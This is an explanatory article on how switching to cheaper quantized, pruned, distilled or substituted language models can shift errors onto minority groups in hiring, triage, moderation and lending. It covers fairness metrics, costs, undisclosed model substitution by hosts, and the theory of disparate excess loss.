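# Fairness and bias when smaller, cheaper language models are used for high-stakes text decisions

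## What is a smaller model, and when is it less fair?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns more text, a label or a score. Organisations use such models to screen job applications, sort patients by urgency, moderate online posts and assess claims. They can often save money, and lose little average accuracy, by swapping the model they started with (the original model) for a cheaper one (the replacement model). But average accuracy can stay almost the same while errors rise for one group of people or many individual decisions change. Studies disagree about how often this happens. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) attributes the disagreement to differences in the models, datasets and measures that researchers have used.

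### Parameters, tokens and inference

A language model consists mainly of numbers, usually billions of them, called parameters or weights. Developers adjust these during training until the model predicts text well. A model's stated size is its parameter count, so an "8B" model has 8 billion parameters. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) apply the term "large language model" to systems trained on anything from hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) puts small language models at hundreds of millions to a few billion parameters. In practice "smaller" is relative, and a 14B model is small when it replaces one ten times its size.

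Inference means running a trained model on new text. Developers train a model once, but users pay for inference every time they submit a CV or a post. A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the parameters. Inference therefore costs less with fewer parameters, fewer bits per parameter or fewer output tokens.

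### Five routes to a cheaper model

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory needed for an 8B model's weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the weights have to be rounded. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the closest available value, and more elaborate methods choose the values to change the model's output less. Most research on quantization and bias concerns post-training quantization, which compresses a finished model. The alternative, quantization-aware training, includes the rounding in training and can lose substantially less accuracy, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). Some methods also round the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes. Researchers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with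 16-bit activations.

Pruning removes parameters that seem to contribute little. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, while structured pruning deletes whole neurons, channels or layers. The survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) notes that structured pruning suits standard hardware better, because it produces a smaller network rather than a large one full of zeros.

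Distillation trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The student typically learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers. If the teacher assigns a 70% probability to an application being suitable, the student's target is 70%, which carries more information than a yes-or-no answer. Developers can combine methods, for example by quantizing a distilled model.

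A customer can also choose a smaller model from the same maker. The Qwen 2.5 models that Hua and colleagues tested range from 0.5B to 14B parameters. For hosted models, price may be a better guide than parameter count, which makers often keep private. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) compared CVs with job descriptions using two OpenAI models. A thousand calls cost $0.73 with GPT-6 Luna and $9.32 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The cheaper model is a separate model with its own weights, not an approximation of the more expensive one, although makers do distil some of their small models from their large ones.

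The fifth route is a decision model, which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options in one pass instead of writing text. Recent examples are JEV, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI, and Laya, an open alternative. Ul Haq and colleagues had decision models and generative models grade CVs against the same seven criteria, including required skills, experience and seniority. The decision models returned probabilities over the possible grades, while the generative models selected a single grade. A fixed formula then turned either kind of output into a score from 0 to 100.

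How much quality a cheaper model loses depends on what the test covers. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026), a study of 120 compressed configurations, found that 8-bit quantization cut memory use by 40–45% and reduced accuracy by less than half a percent. However, a single accuracy figure can make a compressed model look better than it is. In *UniComp* (2026), one pruning method left Llama 3.1 8B with about 84% of its original performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning. Neither comparison separates results by group. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* lists worse bias on underrepresented inputs as a possible effect of aggressive compression, but did not measure it.

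### When a text decision is high-stakes

A text application is high-stakes when its output helps decide whether a person gets a job, medical care, money or a chance to be heard. In hiring, for example, a model may score every CV and a recruiter may read only the top five, so a qualified applicant ranked sixth gets no interview.

The medical example is triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested language models on short case descriptions containing the patient's complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies. If a model underrates the urgency of a case and staff follow its rating, the patient waits too long.

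*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic, against 2% for "Some people are straight". A platform that used those scores to moderate content would delete harmless remarks by or about gay people. In a lending test, Hua and colleagues had a model predict whether a person would default on a loan, then repeated the question with a different age or gender. A wrong prediction of default could lead a lender to reject a reliable borrower.

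Having a human reviewer does not necessarily lower the stakes. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which people relied more on model predictions when the subject was unfamiliar to them, and in which algorithmic risk scores widened racial disparities in people's decisions.

### Measures of fairness

Most fairness measures compare groups. In the formulas below, A is the group a person belongs to, Y is the correct answer and Ŷ is the model's decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. P( … | … ) is the share of cases with the property before the bar, among those that meet the condition after it.

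The group error rate is the simplest measure:

group error rate = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a)

It combines two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the share of cases whose correct answer is no that receive a yes. The false negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share of cases whose correct answer is yes that receive a no. Which mistake is harmful depends on the application. A false positive in hiring gives an unqualified applicant an interview, while a false positive in toxicity detection removes an innocent post.

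The demographic parity difference compares how often each group gets a yes:

demographic parity difference = highest P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − lowest P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

If a model shortlists 30% of men and 22% of women, the difference is 8 percentage points. This measure doesn't use the correct answers, so it is easy to compute but doesn't show whether a shortlist is better than a random one.

Equalized odds brings the correct answers back in. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as the condition that qualified people have the same chance of a yes in every group, and that unqualified people do too. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a software package for fairness testing, turns the condition into one number. It takes the gap between groups in true positive rates (the true positive rate is 1 minus the false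 negative rate) and the gap in false positive rates, and keeps the larger:

equalized odds difference = max(gap in true positive rates, gap in false positive rates)

Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict. Suppose 50% of applicants in one group are qualified and 30% in another. A model that never errs has an equalized odds difference of zero and a demographic parity difference of 20 points, and it could close the demographic parity gap only by making mistakes. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* treats this as a conflict between understandings of fairness that mathematics cannot settle. Equalized odds also depends on trustworthy labels. If the labels come from past recruiters who underrated one group, a model that reproduces their decisions still has an equalized odds difference of zero.

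The counterfactual difference works on individual texts. A tester changes only a demographic cue, such as a name, and records how far the model's score moves:

counterfactual difference = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f(x) is the score for the original text and f(x′) is the score for the altered one. The bars make every change count as positive. If a new name raises half of the scores by 5 points and lowers the other half by 5, the average signed change is zero and the average absolute change is 5. The signed average shows whether one group comes out ahead, while the absolute average shows how much the cue affects scores. For yes-or-no decisions, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports the share of pairs in which the answer reverses. The study ran 18 models on 3,000 transcripts of real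 customer calls, altering details such as the employee's name, job title or past ratings. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of judgements reversed, depending on the model.

Counterfactual tests have two complications. First, some changes of wording should change the answer. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", of which only the first is a common insult. Second, many models give different answers to identical input. In the hiring audit by Ul Haq and colleagues, 5.6% of GPT-6 Luna's fit-or-unfit labels on unchanged CVs differed from the label the model most often gave the same CV. A counterfactual difference means little unless it exceeds this variation, which is called the noise floor.

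A model can also pass a group test and fail a counterfactual one. Garg and colleagues imagine two identity terms that never occur in the same contexts. A classifier could be right about every real comment containing either term, and so satisfy equalized odds, yet misclassify comments when a tester swaps the terms. The reverse can happen too, when a classifier ignores the terms but classifies comments correctly only in one group's contexts.

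### Allocational and representational harm

Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or interviews. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, for instance by completing a sentence about Muslims with a reference to terrorism. Gallegos and colleagues stress that one kind of harm can contribute to the other. They also classify poorer performance on a group's language as representational harm, whereas *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts unequal performance in a separate category, "capability fairness". The classification matters less in high-stakes decisions, because a model that misunderstands one group's writing will also misjudge that group's applications.

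Most research on bias in compressed models has measured representational harm. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier studies, all of which tested for stereotypes but only two of which tested for unfair decisions. In the paper's own, much broader study, about 9,800 of the roughly 61,700 bias prompts test decisions, and the rest test stereotypes, toxicity and sentiment. A typical stereotype test, StereoSet, presents pairs of sentences and records how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical one. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) points out that such benchmarks show whether a model associates a group with a stereotype, but not whether the association changes any decision.

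In high-stakes use the decisions matter most, and even tests that score applicants can miss unfairness in who gets selected. Cyberey and colleagues simulated hiring with ten language models, drawing each pool of candidates from eight combinations of gender and race and selecting those with the highest scores. The gap between groups in average score, a common measure of bias, had almost no correlation (0.13) with the gap in who was selected. With one or two places to fill, only the top-ranked candidates are selected, and two groups with equal average scores can have very different shares of those places. A measure based on rank correlated much more strongly with the selection gap (0.86). It is the share of cross-group pairs in which the first group's candidate ranks higher, minus the share in which the second group's candidate does.

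### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. The employer considers replacing its model with a cheaper one and compares the two models' errors.

| | Group A (9,000) | Group B (1,000) | All (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, original model | 720 (8%) | 120 (12%) | 840 (8.4%) |
| Errors, replacement model | 720 (8%) | 200 (20%) | 920 (9.2%) |
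| Change | 0 | +80 (8 points) | +80 (0.8 points) |

Overall accuracy falls from 91.6% to 90.8%, a loss that many buyers would accept for a large saving. The excess loss, meaning how much worse the replacement does than the original on one group's data, is zero for group A and 8 points for group B. Overall accuracy falls so little because members of B are only a tenth of the applicants, but their share of all errors rises from 14% to 22%. If the replacement had also made 80 fewer errors on A, lowering A's error rate to 7.1%, the overall error rate would have stayed at 8.4%.

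The kind of error also matters. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants in B are qualified. If all 80 additional errors are rejections of qualified people, B's false negative rate rises by 27 points and its selection rate falls by 8 points. If 40 are wrongful rejections and 40 are wrongful acceptances, B's false negative rate still rises by 13 points, but its selection rate stays the same. The demographic parity difference is then also unchanged, as long as A's selection rate does not change.

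Group A's error rate could also stay at 8% despite many flips, which are cases where the original and the replacement give different answers. If the replacement corrects 300 of the original's 720 errors on A and makes 300 new ones, the error rate doesn't change, but 600 members of A receive a different decision.

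## Why do organisations switch to cheaper models?

Model prices vary widely. In the hiring study by Ul Haq and colleagues, the most expensive model cost almost 70 times as much per CV as the cheapest hosted one, but did not rank suitable applicants significantly better. The savings from switching depend on volume, and could range from a few dollars a year for a small employer to hundreds of thousands for a large job platform.

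### The cost of a rented model

Most organisations rent a model from a provider, which runs it on its own computers and charges per token. Providers usually charge one price for input tokens (the instructions, the job description and the CV) and a higher one for output tokens:

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Output includes reasoning tokens, the text that some models generate to work through a problem before they answer. The same message also takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

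The table below uses the list prices from October 2026 and rounded average costs over the study's two sets of CVs.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Jev (decision model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $2.00 | $0.10 | $0.042 |
| Price per million output tokens | $10.00 | $0.50 | none |
| Cost of 1,000 screenings | $9.50 | $0.75 | $0.14 |
| Cost of a million screenings | $9,500 | $750 | $140 |
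| Typical time per screening | 7 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

A price list alone can overstate the saving from switching to a cheaper model. Luna's tokens cost 20 times less than Sol's, but Luna costs only 13 times less per CV. Luna writing longer output would explain the difference. Jev's figures imply about 3,300 input tokens per screening. If the OpenAI models processed roughly the same number, input accounts for about $6.70 of Sol's $9.50, and the remaining $2.80 would pay for about 280 output tokens per CV. The same calculation gives about 840 for Luna. These estimates are rough because models divide text into tokens differently.

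Moving a million applications from Sol to Jev saves about $9,360, or 0.94 cents per application. Moving them to Luna saves slightly less. An employer that receives 10,000 applications a year would save at most $94, which buys about three hours of a recruiter's time at $30 an hour. At that scale, the saving is a poor reason to accept even a small risk of rejecting qualified people.

The price difference matters more as the number of calls grows. A job platform with 100 million applications a year would save about $936,000 by using Jev instead of Sol. Some systems also call the model several times for each person, for example to check each claim in a CV. Fifty calls of the same length would cost about 48 cents per applicant with Sol and 0.7 cents with Jev. A cheaper model also costs less to test for fairness. All the calls in the study, including seven repeat runs and thousands of altered CVs,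 cost $290.87 with Sol and $4.26 with Jev.

### The cost of running a model in-house

An organisation that runs a model itself pays for chips instead of tokens, whether it rents them by the hour or buys them:

cost per call = number of chips × price of a chip-hour ÷ calls completed per hour

The number of chips needed depends largely on memory. Quantizing an 8B model from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks its weights from 16 gigabytes to 4. The chip also needs memory for the intermediate values of every text it is processing. Ul Haq and colleagues ran Laya, the open decision model, on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, which could hold the weights of an 8B model at 4 bits but not at 16.

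Models whose weights take up less memory also generate text faster, because the chip has to read all of the weights from memory to generate each token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data out of its memory, limits how fast it can do this. At 1,000 gigabytes per second, reading 16 gigabytes of weights takes 16 milliseconds, so the model can generate at most about 60 tokens per second for a single text. Reading 4 gigabytes takes 4 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 250 tokens per second.

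The real speed-up is usually less than fourfold. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the chip has to convert the weights back to 16 bits before it calculates with them. A busy server also handles many texts at once and fetches the weights once for the whole batch, so faster fetching saves less time per text. The chip processes all the input tokens of a CV together, and its speed at this stage depends mainly on how fast it can calculate. CV screening involves thousands of input tokens and little output, so it may gain less speed from 4-bit weights than a chatbot would. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, say only that quantization "often" speeds up inference.

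Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and can screen 4,000 CVs in that time, which works out at 50 cents per thousand. If quantization raises the rate to 6,000 an hour, the cost falls to 33 cents per thousand. But the chip costs the same when it is idle, so if only 400 CVs arrive each hour, the cost rises to $5 per thousand. Running a model in-house therefore suits organisations that have a steady stream of work, or reasons other than cost.

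### Pressure on AI budgets in 2026

Companies complained about their AI bills in mid-2026. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) quotes a Bain & Company consultant who advises large businesses and has seen their token costs double "almost every other month". At her example rate of $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers would pay $4 million a month. Uber reportedly used up its annual AI budget in four months. It then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026).

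According to PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, companies moved from chatbots to agents, which use more computing power, and AI providers replaced flat subscriptions with charges per token. Executives responded by capping usage and switching to older, cheaper or open-source models.

Much of that demand went to open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. Their share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, rose from 34% in January to 65% in June, according to a report by the bank Citi cited in the Taiwanese news report *AI運算成本暴增 企業加速轉用平價模型尋求解方* (葉, 2026). Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, compared with an average of $4 for the leading models. By June, Chinese models were also processing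 more tokens on OpenRouter than American ones.

OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, so its figures probably overstate the shift in the wider market. Open-weight models are also not necessarily small. Most of the complaints concern programming tools, on which one employee can spend thousands of dollars a month. They show that managers are under pressure to cut AI spending in general, but they are weak evidence of how many have changed the model that screens applicants or assesses claims.

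Prices then fell. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI released in September, cut costs for its top business customers by 50% compared with the previous versions. Anthropic said its new Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V4.1 Flash, which became the most used model on OpenRouter after its usage rose 172% in a week. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a conference credited open-source models and cheaper releases with helping businesses control their costs.

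If strong models keep getting cheaper, organisations will have less reason to accept weaker ones. Halving the price of Sol again would reduce the saving from switching to Jev from 0.94 to about 0.46 cents per applicant. This is a strong argument against switching for an employer with a few thousand applicants, because the total saving would be small.

This argument is less convincing for heavy users. Cheap models are getting cheaper too, so the ratio between their prices and those of expensive models may hold even as the gap in cents narrows. Organisations also tend to use more AI when it gets cheaper. Mills cites a report by Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that total AI spending was rising as prices per token fell. A company that responds to a price cut by screening more documents, or by screening each one more thoroughly, may end up with the same bill and the same pressure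 to reduce it.

Models are also improving, so a small, cheaper model released this year may outperform the large one that an organisation adopted two years ago. Even if it does, its errors can affect different people from those affected by the old model's errors.

### Speed, privacy and local use

Some organisations switch for speed. Jev took about five minutes to process 1,000 CVs one at a time, while the two OpenAI models took two to three hours. Speed matters less to a recruiter, who can leave a batch running overnight or send many requests at once, than to a triage nurse with a patient at the desk or a platform that checks posts before publishing them. Cheaper models are not always faster, however, as Luna was slower than the more expensive Sol.

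Privacy is another motive. A hospital or an insurer may not want to send personal records to an outside provider. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that customers of the leading AI companies hand over their proprietary data as well as paying for tokens. He was promoting Microsoft's own approach at the time, but the concern is common. A model that runs on the organisation's own machines avoids the problem, but it has to be small enough to run on them. Laya took about a second per CV on a consumer graphics card and incurred no provider's fees, although it ranked applicants barely better than chance.

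Local use also gives the organisation control over the version. Nobody outside can change the weights.

### Switches that the organisation did not choose

Providers of hosted models retire old versions, and customers then have to move to a successor on the provider's schedule, even if they have tested only the old one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that customers kept using older open-weight models after newer ones came out. They suggest this may be because a version that has passed a customer's own tests serves as a stable baseline. When a provider retires that version, the customer has to repeat the tests on the successor.

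Providers can also route requests between models. Some customers look for tools that do this, sending easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. But a provider may also do it without telling anyone. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that diverts requests to another version when a model is under heavy load. Two applicants with identical CVs could then receive decisions from different models because one applied at a busier time of day.

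Customers who use open-weight models choose a host as well as a model. Li and colleagues counted 23 hosts for DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Hosts of the same model can differ in price, speed, the length of text they accept and the precision of the weights. Choosing among hosts cut the cost of one model, Qwen3-32B, by 37.8% compared with buying access from its maker. The study did not establish that the cheaper hosts' answers were equally good, and Li and colleagues work for the company behind AI Ping, the service that supplied the data.

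A host that stores a model's weights at lower precision needs less memory and can serve more customers per chip. Some hosts disclose this in the product's name with a label such as "FP8", an 8-bit number format. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, accepts such labelling and penalises a host only if it keeps the original name while its output differs materially from the original model's.

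Undisclosed differences between hosted models and their published versions are fairly common. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. They collected many answers to the same prompts from each service and from Meta's published weights, then checked whether answers differed more between the two sources than within one source. Eleven of the 31 services failed this test. Quantization could be the cause, but so could errors in a host's settings or hidden watermarks in the text.

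"Shadow APIs" are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a hosted model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 model offerings from three such services, and 11 failed an identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, when the researchers bought access from Google, but about 37% when they bought it from the resellers. The study excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, so its failure rate can't be applied to the suppliers that a hospital or bank would normally use.

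### Detecting a substitution

Customers can rarely find out whether they are using a cheaper version of a model by asking it. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their parameter count or precision, fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. They also trained classifiers to distinguish text by original models from text by 8-bit copies, but accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

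Newer methods compare large numbers of answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so the mix of answers can help identify it. The tester compares this mix with one from a trusted source. A test takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. It usually detects when a service has replaced the model completely. However, a change in settings, such as a hidden instruction added by the service, can also change the mix, so a failed test does not prove substitution.

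A service may also replace the model for only some requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe the resulting answers as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

When a host sends only some requests to a substitute for the advertised model, a tester needs more requests to detect it the smaller that share is. A tester using the IRIS method asks the model for random numbers or strings. Among pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well enough, it caught the substitution 85% of the time on average when 30% of requests went to the substitute, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. The IRIS paper attributes these differences to quantization and to the low-level software that runs the calculations. Two hosts of the same model may therefore rarely be interchangeable, even if both are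 honest.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish services that substitute another model from those that run the advertised model with different settings. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for this. It then counts the answers that are still highly surprising and compares the count with what differences in settings alone would produce. A test takes 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents in the experiments. When a service replaced 10% of answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental setups. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the method never detected the substitution.

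The definition of honesty in *API-TAIL* allows 8-bit weights, so a service could pass while running a compressed copy, which is a limitation for high-stakes decisions. A broader limitation is that the tests compare answers to generic prompts and do not measure errors by group. Cai and colleagues mention that quantization might introduce biases, but they did not test for any.

All of these methods need a reference to compare with, either the published weights or a trusted service. For a proprietary model, the trusted service is normally the maker's own, which can't serve as a reference if the maker changed the model. Gao and colleagues suggest using the service's earlier answers instead. An organisation can do this only if it saved enough of the original model's answers while it still had access to that model.

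## How can compression push errors onto minority groups?

Compression can harm a minority group when that group's cases depend on details of the model that matter little for everyone else. Most of the research behind this idea dates from 2019 to 2023 and used image classifiers. A common one, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, roughly 700 times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter language model. These experiments show what compression can do, but language models need to be tested separately.

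### Which cases change

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned, or removed, between 30% and 90% of the weights from classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing half of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%. Accuracy fell much more in some categories than in others. It departed significantly from the overall trend in 170 categories at 50% pruning and in 637 at 90%. About 50 categories would pass the study's significance test by chance, so the 68 that passed at 30% pruning are weak evidence of an uneven effect. Quantization to 8 bits had a milder effect, with 119 to 144 categories affected.

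Two networks trained from different random starting points disagree on some images even without pruning. To separate the effect of pruning from this chance disagreement, the researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and 30 without pruning, then compared the most common label each set gave to every test image. At 90% pruning, the labels differed from those of the unpruned set on about 10% of the test images, or roughly 5,100. Some of these differences probably still reflect chance, because storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32, which barely alters a network, also changed the most common label on about 2,000 images.

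The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which labelled only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images without telling them which were which. Choosing between similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, was necessary for 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) and to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%).

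ImageNet's categories are mostly objects and animals, so Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) looked at groups of people in a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. They trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table shows the approximate error rates before and after pruning.

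| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| False negative rate | 63% | 68% | 19% | 27% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

The paper concludes that compression amplifies bias against underrepresented groups, emphasizing that false positives rose by 50% for men and only 6% for women. But false negatives rose more for women, and the total error rate rose by about a quarter for both. These results are stronger evidence that compression changes error rates unevenly than that it always harms the rarer group. Even before compression, the model misclassified most blond men.

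### A bound on each group's excess loss

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical account of why some groups suffer more. It concerns the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss is high when a model gives the correct answers a low probability. If J_a(θ) is the average loss on group a's data with the original weights θ, and θ′ stands for the weights after pruning, the group's excess loss is:

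R(a) = J_a(θ′) − J_a(θ)

To see what R(a) depends on, write Δ for the change in the weights, θ′ − θ, and approximate the loss near the original weights by its slope and its curvature:

R(a) ≈ Δ·g_a + ½ Δᵀ H_a Δ

Here g_a is the gradient, which lists how fast the group's loss changes as each weight changes. H_a is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient itself changes. Each term is largest when the weights move in the worst possible direction, which gives an upper bound:

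R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ × ‖Δ‖ + ½ × λ(H_a) × ‖Δ‖² + remainder

- ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change in the weights. Heavier pruning makes it larger. It is the same for every group, because all groups share one model.
- ‖g_a‖ is the size of the gradient. If it is large, a small change in the weights can alter the group's loss a lot.
- λ(H_a) is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures the sharpest upward curve in the group's loss. If it is large, the loss can climb quickly as the weights move further.
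- The remainder shrinks with the cube of ‖Δ‖, so it matters little when the change is small.

Differences between groups in this bound therefore come from the gradient and the Hessian. The same formula applies to quantization, with Δ as the rounding error, although Tran and colleagues studied only pruning.

The gradient depends on a group's size. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where no small change in the weights can lower the average loss. The average gradient is then zero. If group A supplies 90% of the training data and group B 10%:

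0.9 g_A + 0.1 g_B = 0, so g_B = −9 g_A

At the minimum of the average loss, B's gradient is nine times as large as A's and points the opposite way. Moving the weights could still lower B's loss, but doing so would raise A's, which counts nine times as much in the average.

The following example uses invented values and a weight change of 0.5, and leaves out the remainder.

| | Majority | Minority |
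|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gradient term | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
| Curvature term | ½ × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05 | ½ × 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Bound on excess loss | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The minority's loss could rise by four times as much as the majority's. Halving the weight change to 0.25 lowers the upper bounds on these increases to about 0.02 for the majority and 0.08 for the minority, so gentler compression reduces both the possible harm to each group and the gap between them.

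The Hessian term is linked to how certain the model is. Tran and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no classifier, the largest eigenvalue has an upper bound that grows with the model's errors and with the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. Cases near 50% are close to the decision boundary, where the answer switches from no to yes. If compression lowers every score by 3 points, an applicant at 52% goes from acceptance to rejection, while one at 95% is still accepted. A group with many borderline cases will have more changed decisions. Hua and colleagues also connect changed answers in quantized language models to uncertainty.

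### Results on face images

Tran and colleagues tested the account on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They used a ResNet-18 classifier to predict ethnicity. Images labelled White made up 42% of the set, and those labelled Others made up 7%. Before pruning, the classifier was accurate on the White group, which had a small gradient, and much less accurate on Others, which had a large one. As pruning increased, accuracy on Others dropped sharply, while accuracy on the White group held steady and then rose at high levels of pruning.

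A further experiment supports the link between group size and gradient. In a gender classifier, men initially had a larger gradient than women. When the researchers repeated the men's images enough times in the training data, the men's gradient became smaller than the women's.

The ethnicity result has a weakness, however, because the group was also the label the classifier had to predict. A pruned classifier that chose the rare label less often would lose accuracy on Others and gain some on White, regardless of how it processed the faces. A hiring model instead predicts suitability, and both groups contain suitable and unsuitable people. Another of the paper's tests separates group from label by comparing a small ethnicity-prediction network's accuracy across age groups. With ordinary pruning, the gap between the best and worst age groups shrank from 17.9 points with 30% of the weights removed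 to 13.4 points with 90% removed, contrary to the paper's main finding.

### What the bound leaves open

An upper bound limits how much a group's loss can rise, but the actual loss may rise less or even fall. In the two-group example, the gradients point in opposite directions. If the weights move in the direction that is worst for the minority, the gradient term adds 0.09 to the minority's loss and subtracts 0.01 from the majority's. Moving the weights the other way reverses these changes, so the term lowers the minority's loss by 0.09 and raises the majority's by 0.01. A large gradient therefore makes the minority's loss more sensitive to compression in either direction.

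In both cases the effects cancel in the overall average, since 0.1 × 0.09 equals 0.9 × 0.01. This is one way average performance can stay flat while a small group's results change. Where the average loss is at a minimum, it cannot curve downwards in any direction, so the curvature term tends to raise losses, and it can raise them most for groups with sharp curvature.

In a recent speech-recognition experiment, compression raised the error rate for one group while the average improved. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, studied a system in which an audio encoder processes speech and a 3B language model writes the transcript. They removed two of the encoder's 32 layers and retrained the part that connects it to the language model. The share of words transcribed wrongly fell from 21.6% to 21.1% overall and from 21.5% to 19.0% for Native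 American speakers, but it rose from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate. The overall rate fell even though Black speakers supplied 30% of the test recordings, more than any other group. With eight layers removed, the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

The hidden loss did not appear with two smaller encoders, whose average error rose as soon as the researchers removed any layers. It also did not appear on a second set of recordings, Common Voice, where the relative gaps between accents stayed roughly stable. The researchers trained each version only once, so part of the 0.9-point rise could be due to random variation in training.

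The mathematics has other gaps. The proof that a smaller group has a larger gradient works only for two groups. With shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, the two larger groups' gradients can cancel each other and leave the smallest group with a gradient of zero. Even with two groups, the proof establishes only the ratio of the gradients, not their size. If a model fits every training example almost perfectly, both gradients are close to zero and a ratio of nine hardly matters. The approximation also assumes a small change in the weights, which is doubtful when pruning removes 90% of them.

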